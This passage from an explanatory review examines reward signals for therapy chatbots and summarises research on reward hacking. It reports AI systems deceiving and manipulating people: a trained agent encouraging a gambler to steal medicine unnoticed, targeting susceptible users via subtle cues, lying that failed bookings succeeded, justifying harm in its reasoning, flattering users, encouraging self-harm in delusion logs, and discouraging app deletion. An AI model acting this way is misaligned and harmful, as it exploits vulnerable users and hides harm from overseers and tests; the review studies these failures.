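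The weak point is the reference reasoning, which Yang and colleagues had to infer because counsellors don't say aloud what they are thinking. They showed a language model the counsellor's actual reply and asked it for reasoning that could have led to that reply. They kept the reasoning if it helped GPT-4o write a reply closer to the counsellor's than it wrote without the reasoning. They therefore still chose which reasoning to treat as correct by how closely a reply matched a therapist's text. The method produced 31,444 sets of notes from 110 staged demonstrations of counselling sessions.

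A language model can find a plausible reason for almost any reply, including one that the counsellor gave out of habit. Counselling experts checked the reference notes for 60 moments in the sessions and rated 71% to 79% of the judgements about the client accurate, depending on the item. They therefore considered roughly a quarter of the judgements wrong, and the reward penalises the model for disagreeing with those judgements. The trained model's notes were about as accurate as the reference notes, at 72% to 81%.

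Reinforcement learning added little to what the model had learned from imitating the reference notes. With Llama 3 70B writing the replies, reflections per question rose from 1.04 to 1.13, and the share of replies consistent with motivational interviewing rose from 87.1% to 88.5%. Human counsellors in the good demonstration sessions averaged 1.28 reflections per question.

Simulated clients expressed motivation to change in 49.5% of sessions with the complete system, compared with 30.5% with Llama given only a description of the task. Yang and colleagues do not report this rate for the version without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the reward contributed to the difference.

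### Inferring the bond from a transcript

The *working alliance* is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf used it as a reward in several systems from 2022 and 2023, including *SupervisorBot*. These systems learned from transcripts which topic to recommend next to a human therapist, and did not talk to clients themselves.

Researchers usually measure the alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire of statements about the relationship. Lin and co-authors converted each statement, and each turn of the conversation, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The closer a turn was to the statements, the higher its alliance score. The score provides a reward at every turn without asking the client anything.

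Such a comparison is better at detecting a sentence's topic than whether the speaker agrees. "We never agreed on any goals" closely matches a statement about agreed goals, although it describes a bad alliance. A chatbot that writes its own replies could raise the score by talking often about trust and shared goals, while a system that only recommends topics to a therapist has limited room to do this.

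### Learning from experts' comparisons

Experts can also compare replies directly. Slingshot AI reportedly gets the main part of Ash's reward this way. According to Nebius, its computing supplier, the company trained a reward model on thousands of comparisons written by clinical experts. A second model draws on hundreds of thousands of user interactions, including cues in users' language and the ratings and returns mentioned earlier.

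Nebius claims that the experts' comparisons keep Ash aligned with good long-term clinical outcomes. But the comparisons record what experts think will help, and Nebius doesn't describe checking them against how clients later fared. It also doesn't say how many experts took part, how often they agreed, whether they compared single replies or whole conversations, or what weights the final score uses.

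The missing weights matter because the model with the largest weight may not have the most influence on the score. Suppose the experts' model counts for 60% of the score and the users' model for 40%, and both rate two replies. Reply A challenges the client, and reply B soothes her.

| Reply | Experts' model | Users' model | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, challenging | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
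| B, soothing | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Training favours B, even though the experts' model scores A higher and has the larger weight, because the gap between the two replies' scores is much larger in the users' model. Working out whose preferences Ash learns would require knowing how much each model's scores vary between replies to the same message.

Slingshot's descriptions don't settle the matter. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a safety study of Ash, describes a model pre-trained on psychotherapy data and then aligned by supervised fine-tuning on experts' annotations, which is imitation and needs no reward. In its launch announcement, Slingshot also says that fine-tuning by its clinical team taught Ash when to challenge someone, stay silent or end a conversation. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and could strengthen or weaken these habits, depending on the reward. The paper on Ash by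 Zhu, Cahn and colleagues is more technical but mainly about learning from users' behaviour.

Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, come closest to stating a principle. Three of the four authors work for Slingshot. They write that AI tools built for mental health use rewards focused on health improvement and clinical appropriateness "in addition to or instead of" usage and satisfaction, two options that lead to different agents.

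In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, Slingshot AI says one of its design principles is to discourage extensive use, for instance by not supporting endless conversations. Rewarding returns to the app is compatible with this principle, since a client can come back often for short conversations. But the reward would work against the principle if longer or more frequent use made people more likely to return.

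### How well the judges recognise a good reply

A developer needs to know whether a reward model or AI judge can distinguish good replies from bad ones. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this for cognitive behavioural therapy. Its 118 cases, each with six sessions, come from the American Psychological Association's website, textbooks and a collection of synthetic dialogues. At 13,893 points in these cases, a judge receives a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest turns. It must then pick the counsellor's original reply from among worse ones.

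Ten language models wrote the worse replies, with instructions to include subtle faults. The faults came from a research review that lists 21 kinds of negative experience clients have in therapy, such as feeling judged, not being listened to and losing hope. Zhou and colleagues discarded replies that were incomplete, unsafe or very different in length from those of real counsellors, so that the judges could not rely on these obvious signs. Three licensed practitioners read 200 of the pairs and preferred the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

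In about half of the cases, the judge had to choose between the original and one bad reply. In the rest, there were four bad replies, and the judge succeeded only if it put the original above all of them. The table shows six of the 16 judges. The reward models score each reply, while the AI judges are general language models that pick the best one.

| Judge | Type | Correct with one bad reply | Correct with four bad replies |
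|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AI judge | 84% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | AI judge | 78% | 73% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 73% | 46% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | Reward model | 70% | 40% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | AI judge | 65% | 40% |
| Guessing at random | – | 50% | 20% |

All 16 judges did worse when they had to compare the good reply with four bad ones instead of one. Some decline is inevitable, because each added reply is another chance to make a mistake. If the best reward model had an 86% chance of getting each comparison right and its errors were independent, it would rank the good reply above all four bad ones in about 55% of cases (0.86⁴). It did so in 67%, so its errors probably cluster in cases where it misjudges several replies at once.

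The test with four bad replies is closer to what happens when a developer optimises against the judge. GRPO compares several replies to the same message, so a single bad reply with an inflated score can rank first, and drawing more replies gives more chances of this. The two tests can also rank judges differently. DeepSeek came ninth with one bad reply and first with four, so a developer who looked only at the easier test would have passed over it.

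Even the harder test could overstate or understate how often the judge would reward harmful replies during training. Four in five replies in PRMB's lists are bad by design. An ordinary agent produces a smaller share of bad replies, so the judge would at first reward harmful ones less often than these figures suggest. But training then makes the agent produce more of whatever faults the judge overlooks, and a fixed list of candidates can't measure how much those faults would increase.

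A developer can easily end up with a weak judge. MIThinker, for example, uses the Skywork model in the table, which ranked 14th of the 16 overall, to score how reasonable its reasoning is. The model may do better at this task, since judging a counsellor's notes is different from judging replies, but PRMB gives no evidence that a general reward model can judge therapy well enough to be used without a test.

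### Harms that build up slowly

Zhou and colleagues also looked at which faults six of the strongest judges missed. With one bad reply, the judges were right 85.8% of the time when the fault was a therapist's misbehaviour, such as judging or belittling the client. Their accuracy was 79.4% for bad effects of treatment, such as growing problems, lost hope or unpleasant feelings. With four bad replies, even the strongest judges often scored below 65% on these three effects.

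The difference of about six points is modest, but it concerns the harms that matter most for lasting improvement. No judge can see a loss of hope in one reply and a summary, because it develops over weeks, whereas a belittling remark is visible in the reply itself. A judge that became very good at penalising unpleasant feelings would also mark down useful but uncomfortable suggestions, such as the bus ride in the earlier example.

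Most attempts to improve the judges by changing their instructions failed. Asking them to reason step by step before choosing lowered accuracy with four bad replies from 63% to 58% for GPT-4o-mini and from 40% to 25% for LLaMA-3.2-3B. Giving the judges relevant reference material was the only change that helped consistently, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's score by just three points.

Language models wrote PRMB's bad replies on instruction, and an agent in training may develop faults that the instructions didn't cover. Some of the "good" replies come from synthetic cases, so a judge can score well by favoring what another language model produced as good therapy. The practitioners checked pairs but not the lists with four bad replies. All 16 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

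Zhou and colleagues checked whether a high rank on PRMB predicts better replies in use. Each reward model picked the best of 16 replies from small language models, and the researchers measured how similar the chosen replies were to a reference counsellor's. The ranking on PRMB correlated with this result at 0.70, and the ranking on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, at 0.63. The published *p*-values imply that the comparison included only nine reward models, too few to show that PRMB is the better predictor. The check also goes back to judging replies by their similarity to a therapist's text, a measure that Zhou and colleagues concede does not fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

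### Whether AI judges agree with clinicians

The best result for AI judges comes from the psychiatric intake study, where psychiatrists rated the agent trained on an AI grader's scores above its untrained version. Judging whether a reply will help is harder than grading an intake interview. For *CounselBench* (2025), mental-health professionals completed 2,000 evaluations of answers to counselling questions. AI judges rated the language models' answers higher than the professionals did and missed safety problems that the professionals noticed.

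An AI judge can also be too harsh. Zhang and Ive checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings of their GPT-2 models by hand and concluded that it had scored around 20 replies too low. Uniform harshness would not affect training, but missed safety problems would, because unsafe replies would then score as high as safe ones, or higher if they were warmer or more fluent.

Clinicians also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. All three practitioners chose the same reply in only 84% of the PRMB pairs, although one reply in each pair had a deliberate fault. They would presumably agree less often about two competent replies, and training depends more on such choices as the agent improves. A reward model trained on the majority view would then learn the majority's school of therapy or preferred style.

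### Do the judged qualities predict recovery?

Even an AI judge that matched clinicians perfectly would produce useful scores only if the qualities clinicians look for lead to recovery. Researchers have studied this link in human therapists for decades.

Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (2018). The alliance between therapist and patient correlated with outcome at 0.28, and so accounted for about 8% of the variance in outcomes. In *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (2010), Webb, DeRubeis and Barber pooled 36 studies of how closely therapists followed the treatment method (adherence) and how skilfully they applied it (competence). Adherence correlated with outcome at 0.02 and competence at 0.07, neither significantly different from zero.

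These results are a problem for developers, because rubrics and expert comparisons mostly reward adherence and competence. Skill may still matter despite a correlation near zero, because therapists in trials have usually had similar training and may vary too little in skill to produce a large correlation. A language model that hasn't been trained in therapy can make mistakes that no trained therapist would, and correcting those could matter a great deal. Competence also correlated more strongly with outcome in studies of depression.

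Therapists also adapt to their clients, and may follow the manual most carefully with those who are doing badly, which would hide a real benefit of adherence. Similarly, a heating system runs hardest on the coldest days, so its fuel use may not correlate with the indoor temperature even though it heats the house. Webb and colleagues' figures therefore do not settle whether competence affects recovery, but they give a developer no reason to assume that a higher competence score means more recovery.

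The correlation for the alliance could be misleading in the other direction, because a client who already feels better may like her therapist more as a result. In a small 1990 study of cognitive therapy for depression, DeRubeis and Feeley found that earlier improvement predicted the later alliance, but the alliance did not predict later improvement. In 2020, Flückiger and colleagues analyzed session-by-session data from 5,350 people in 17 studies. In the first seven sessions, a better alliance predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, and fewer symptoms also predicted a better alliance. The influence probably runs both ways, though such data can't rule out a third cause, such as good news at home.

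Each version of an agent is like a therapist with many clients, so the most relevant evidence for choosing between agents comes from comparing therapists. In *Untangling the Alliance–Outcome Correlation* (2007), Baldwin, Wampold and Imel studied 331 clients of 80 therapists. Therapists whose clients reported better alliances on average had better outcomes, but differences in alliance among clients of the same therapist did not predict who improved. This supports using the average alliance to compare finished agents. It gives weaker support for training on alliance scores, because the therapists had not been trained to raise those scores, as an agent would be over thousands of updates.

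The alliance with a chatbot may also mean something different from the alliance with a human therapist. Van Swearingen and colleagues asked 1,284 new users of the chatbot Ash how often they and Ash were "working towards mutually agreed upon goals". The average answer rose from 3.38 out of 5 around the first session to 3.64 after four weeks. Life satisfaction, satisfaction with relationships, sleep and days spent out of the house also improved slightly, but the study had no control group and included only people who answered both questionnaires.

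People who used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes reported a better alliance and slightly better functioning at week four, after adjustment for their first answers. People who sent more messages also reported a better alliance, but the number of messages didn't predict any of the four measures of functioning. Sending more messages may not cause the better alliance, since people who like Ash presumably write to it more. But if it does, an agent trained on alliance ratings could learn to keep clients writing without improving their functioning.

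## Approval and continued use as the reward

The easiest scores to collect come from clients. An app can put a thumbs-up button under every reply and log each time a client returns, without using any of a clinician's time. Slingshot AI has used both signals in part of Ash's reward, and makers of general chatbots have trained on similar ones. Unlike the moods of simulated clients, these signals come from real people, but they record what a person liked or did, which in therapy may differ from what helps them.

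### Relief now, recovery later

A rating given straight after a reply can reflect only what the client has felt so far, and some effective treatments make clients feel worse before they help. A client with obsessive-compulsive disorder may repeatedly ask the agent whether she could have left the gas on. Reassurance calms her within minutes but strengthens the habit of asking, so she asks again the next day. In exposure and response prevention, a standard psychological treatment, she practises leaving the question unanswered until the doubt troubles her less.

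Suppose a client asks an agent for reassurance every day for six weeks, gets it, and rates each answer 8 out of 10. An agent that instead helps her resist the urge to ask for reassurance gets 4 a day for two weeks and 6 a day for two more, after which she no longer needs to ask. The ratings for reassurance total 336 and average 8, while the ratings for the treatment that worked total 140 and average 5. Lengthening the episode to cover the whole course of treatment would not correct this reward, because a client who has recovered stops giving ratings.

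*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, quotes a user with health anxiety who described asking ChatGPT for data on illnesses, knowing that such requests led to spiralling. ChatGPT supplied the figures without question and offered to do more.

Ending therapy creates the same conflict. A good therapist prepares clients to manage alone, but a client who enjoys the conversations may give a poor rating to the suggestion that she no longer needs them.

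Ratings still contain useful information. A thumbs-down can show that the agent misread a message or ignored a question, and some clients rate uncomfortable advice highly because they see its point. Rewarding approval is most dangerous when a reply's immediate and later effects are opposite, as they are with reassurance.

### Why clients stay and why they leave

Some clients stop using an app because they have recovered, and others because it has not helped them. The invented figures below show outcomes after eight weeks for three versions of an agent, each used by 100 clients.

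| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered and left | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Gave up and left | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Still using the app | 40 | 60 | 60 |

More clients keep using version B than version A because fewer of them recover and leave. Version C also has more continuing clients than A, but because fewer give up. A reward for continued use gives B and C the same score, higher than A's, even though three times as many clients recover with A as with B.

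Return visits also mean different things at different stages of treatment. Few clients can have recovered by the second day, so leaving then usually means that the app did not suit them. This supports the Ash developers' argument that people must come back to benefit. After six months, a daily visit could equally be a sign of a long illness, a useful routine or dependence. Developers therefore have better grounds for rewarding the first few returns than much later ones.

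The Ash and Limbic Care studies support this. Some of the people who stopped using Ash early had already improved, though most had not. Limbic Care's users spent far longer on the app than others spent on a workbook, but they did not improve measurably more.

### An agent trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what an agent learns when its reward is users' approval. In one of the four settings, simulated clients talked to a chatbot therapist. Each client described a problem in one of twelve areas, including drinking, gambling, theft and violence, and expressed a strong wish to give in to it. The clients gave high ratings to replies that supported the wish.

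The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters and ordinary safety training. Another copy played the client and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the agent with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples, to make replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely. They collected new conversations with the updated agent and repeated the process.

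Within a few rounds, the agent was encouraging the harmful wishes. In one published example, a pharmacist who gambles asks for permission to take medicine from work and sell it, promising to replace it when she wins. The trained agent calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. The original model almost never did this, but random variation among the agent's replies produced enough examples for training to reinforce.

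In that experiment every client rewarded encouragement, which Williams and colleagues consider unrealistic for therapy. They therefore trained other versions on a mixture of clients, most of whom rewarded sensible advice. The agent received background notes about each client, which described those who rewarded encouragement as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of clients were of this kind, the agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give the others appropriate advice.

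A small calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose sensible advice scores 7 with ordinary clients and 5 with susceptible ones, while encouragement scores 3 and 9 respectively.

| Agent's behaviour | Average rating with 2% susceptible clients |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 6.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 3.12 |
| Encouragement for susceptible clients only | 7.04 |

Targeting raises the average score by only 0.08, which a developer watching that average would hardly notice. But with susceptible clients, encouragement scores four points higher than good advice, so training strongly favours changing the agent's behaviour in those conversations, and just as strongly favours leaving it unchanged in the others.

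The agent could identify susceptible clients without being told that they were gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of client, the notes differed only in the client's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible clients and blue for the rest. The agent learned to target the susceptible clients even faster. In another version, both kinds of client began with identical messages, so the agent could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible clients and 20% of those with the others. Any detail that correlates with a client's ratings can therefore become a cue, so removing sensitive information from the notes would not reliably prevent targeting.

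### What mixing, filtering and testing achieved

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the damage by adding standard safety examples to every round of training. This reduced the harm in the therapy setting very little, even when the examples made up to 75% of the training data. This may be because the examples came from general collections that did not cover the situations in which clients rewarded encouragement.

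The second remedy used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which the agent had behaved harmfully, regardless of the client's rating. The researchers tried four versions of the filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently the best.

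In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, and the conversations it let through were much milder than the agent's average conversation. The agent could still learn from these borderline cases to encourage clients. A reply that is just acceptable can move the policy a little in the wrong direction, and the next round starts from that changed policy.

Filtering had a different side effect when the agent's task was to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Without a filter, the agent learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped the lying, but the agent learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. In therapy, a filter that catches open encouragement of drinking might similarly leave an agent that never raises the subject, and a judge would find that omission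 harder to detect than a dangerous sentence. Williams and colleagues did not report that result for therapy.

Standard tests detected little of this. Williams and colleagues ran one test of toxic language and two of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. Agents trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model, and the therapy agent trained with 2% susceptible clients scored no differently from it. The test prompts were requests for facts or for feedback on a poem, so they contained none of the cues that set off the harmful replies. Adding safety data improved the scores on these tests while the agent remained harmful in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the safety data had worked.

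The researchers also asked a trained agent to write out its reasoning before replying. The agent nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the client, although its training had not included such reasoning. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, so this is weak evidence of any intention. But a reviewer looking for openly malicious reasoning could miss the problem.

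### How far the experiment can be trusted

The study shows that this failure can happen but does not estimate how often. Its simulated clients were designed to reward harmful encouragement, and nobody has measured what share of real therapy clients would do so. Each therapy conversation was a single message and a single reply, so the agent could not build trust or face the consequences of bad advice. Ratings were also more frequent than in real use. The researchers had wanted the simulator to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, but models followed such instructions poorly, so every reply received a rating.

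When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to increase harmful behaviour beyond the level they had seen with one or two turns. They expect better methods for long conversations to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but training on ratings from a longer period could also penalise bad advice, if clients who relapse go on to give lower ratings.

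The same researchers repeated the training with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again rose sharply. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an accident of Llama's training, though this was not an independent replication, since the simulated situations and ratings came from the same design. Today's models are much stronger than any of these, which could make them better at refusing harmful requests or at recognising who would reward them.

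Williams and colleagues did not test with real users because it would have been expensive and, in these situations, ethically doubtful. Companies have since reported the results of training on real users' approval, using less extreme rewards alongside other objectives.

### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such training at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a reply was to get one.

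One reason for choosing hearts was that users who gave them were more likely to remain active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of remaining active. For a group in which 40% would otherwise have stayed, that corresponds to about 42%. The correlation is small, and it relates a measure of liking to a measure of use, so it does not show whether the chatbot helped users.

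The reward model looked reliable before training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights on hearts in the reward. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

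| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The agent therefore learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said it turn after turn, most often when a user's message was unclear. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward.

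This is an unusually clear case of reward hacking with real users. The reward model correctly predicted when people would give more hearts. The mistake was treating a heart as a sign of a good reply when it often meant that the conversation was over. Checking the model's predictions against real hearts could not have exposed that mistake.

A goodbye is harmless in itself, but fewer questions would be a serious loss in therapy. In one pair of replies to an unhappy user, the version with no heart reward ends with a question about what is on the user's mind. The higher-scoring reply omits the question and gives the user a remark that hard times pass, then a list of resources. Hearts also increased most in emotional uses, such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. The increase was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128.

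The "bye" result also shows that approval and continued use can conflict. Users give a goodbye a heart, but it shortens the conversation, so a reward for length would have discouraged it. Combining the two rewards might prevent this behaviour, but both would still favour a pleasant agent that clients never stop needing.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeated updates to chatbots already in public use, reports similar problems with predicted thumbs-up. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the reward model scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The mood of earlier turns affected the scores too, so a poor reply could score well because the user was already happy. The developers stopped using such signals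 as a direct reward and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

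OpenAI's longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, adds that the update introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. According to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

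The same thing can happen when a developer adds users' ratings to experts' comparisons in a therapy reward, as in the earlier example, where the signal with the smaller weight decided which reply won. OpenAI has not published the weights or an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so its account supports the view that user ratings contributed but doesn't show how much.

Ratings misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter's report on the episode, recounts that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it in a comparison with the old version liked it. OpenAI went with the users. A test that asks people which version they prefer isn't an independent check on training that rewarded their preferences.

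OpenAI responded by promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some models earlier. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people have done what they came for, though it also tracks whether they return. These changes are sensible for a general assistant, but long-term satisfaction would still be a proxy for recovery, because a client can be satisfied for months with an agent that helps her avoid what she fears.

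### What happens to people who use agreeable chatbots

Neither company's account reports how users fared afterwards. Some experiments have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and measured effects beyond approval.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer training on those ratings would have reinforced the version that made people less willing to reconcile. The study measured intentions shortly after the conversation, though, so it does not show whether anyone's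 relationships or health got worse.

In a longer experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) recruited 1,400 American adults through a paid research panel and assigned them to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters they chose from a list weighted towards unwise plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week the researchers also asked participants whether they preferred AI or people for advice. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with people seem harder and less satisfying. If this happened in therapy, a client could come to prefer the agent partly because it had made the alternatives less attractive, and her return visits would raise its reward.

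The study tested sycophancy on topics where it is most likely to do harm. Agreeing with a sound plan would presumably do less harm. The participants were also a general sample paid to complete set conversations, and they are quite different from people looking for treatment.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a chatbot tried to form a relationship by adjusting the model's internal activity. A moderate amount of relationship-seeking made the chatbot most appealing and produced the most attachment, but a month of regular use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. This is evidence against treating attachment as a sign of progress, though finding no benefit on average is not the same as finding harm.

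Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, have not had clear effects overall either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika for ten minutes a day over three weeks with people who played word games for the same time, and the two groups did not differ significantly in social health. The researchers asked the Replika group not to disclose sensitive information, so their chats were unlike conversations with a therapy agent. Ten minutes a day is also far less than the heaviest users spend.

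The effects of heavy chatbot use are hard to study by experiment because people choose how much they use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and dependence and less time with other people. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) finds that companionship use is associated with lower well-being, especially among intensive users, but acknowledges that either could lead to the other.

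Following the same people over time reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found almost no direct link between how intensively people used a chatbot and their later well-being, after adjusting for their earlier well-being (coefficient 0.00, interval −0.11 to 0.11). It reports indirect harm through reduced contact with other people. This is plausible, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and some other event, such as moving to a new city, could have both increased their use and reduced their contact with friends. The analysis also excluded people who stopped using a chatbot, whether because they recovered or because they were disappointed.

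Together, the experiments give fairly good evidence that people can prefer a chatbot that serves them worse in some respect. Evidence of lasting harm to mental health is much weaker, and none of these trials tested a treatment for a disorder.

### Conversations that ended in delusion

A few users have come to serious harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose long conversations with chatbots involved delusions, such as the belief that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or woken a conscious AI. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

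The researchers found participants through a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, the support group Human Line Project, and journalists who had covered such cases. They excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. The study can therefore describe what these conversations were like, but not how common they are or how many people had similar conversations without being harmed.

A language model labelled the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the majority view of human readers about 78% of the time. Most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, though the paper gives the share as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as conscious or as having feelings in 21.2%.

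After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims by the chatbot to be conscious were associated with conversations more than 50% longer. If such messages cause people to stay, an agent rewarded for conversation length could learn to produce them. The association could also arise because people who are already deeply involved write more and draw out more affection.

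The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which happened in 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested other help in 56%. In about 10% it encouraged or assisted self-harm. After 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper's chart shows encouragement in a third of cases and discouragement in 17%. (Its text elsewhere gives 17% as the rate of encouragement, apparently by mistake.)

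None of this shows how training contributed. When the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, but the conversations covered months of use, not just the days when the withdrawn update was live. A model's replies in the logs could come from its original training text, its instructions, the user's messages or any part of its reward. To isolate the effect of using approval as a reward, a developer would have to compare models that differ only in that reward, as Williams and colleagues did in simulation and Han and colleagues did in public use.

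### When validation is treatment

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines *social reward hacking* as an AI's use of social cues to shape what a person wants or believes, so that it gains short-term reward at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. Its examples of such rewards are longer conversations, better ratings and more disclosure of personal information, which is much the same thing that DeepSAGE's self-disclosure score rewards.

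The concept is broader than flattery because it includes changing what the client values, the problem Carroll and colleagues raised. Kirk and colleagues point out that neither the developer nor the user needs to intend any of this. They also include emotional appeals that discourage people from leaving, and mention that Replika chatbots have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app.

The definition of social reward hacking depends on what serves a person's long-term well-being, which the developer can't measure. Kirk and colleagues treat the choice between present comfort and later growth as a dilemma and don't propose a general answer. A warm transcript could therefore be evidence of either social reward hacking or good care.

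Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Many people complained about flattery, and some compared their reliance on it to an addiction. But others dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out affirming replies and found them supportive. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing such behaviour altogether would be a mistake. The posts come from people who chose to write about the subject and don't include any measure of later health, so they show that some users value affirmation, but not that it is therapeutic.

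Clinical practice offers better support for this view. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which Marsha Linehan developed for people at high risk of suicide, combines validation with pressure to change. Moore and colleagues similarly note that acknowledging the feelings behind suicidal thoughts can help, while indulging fantasies of suicide or violence may make matters worse. They nevertheless count reflective summaries, which made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, as sycophancy. Counsellors routinely use such summaries, and MIThinker's developers treated a high rate of them as a mark of good counselling. The overall rate of sycophancy in the logs therefore includes some behaviour that would be normal for a therapist.

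The value of validation depends on what the agent validates. Suppose a client is furious with his brother. "Anyone would be hurt by that" accepts his feeling, whereas "he deserves whatever you do to him" endorses an attack. If the client gives both replies a thumbs-up, the agent cannot learn from that reward to prefer the first. A crude penalty for agreeing with clients would discourage both replies, and a client who feels that nobody understands him may leave before he is ready to hear anything more difficult.

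## Reward designs meant to limit gaming

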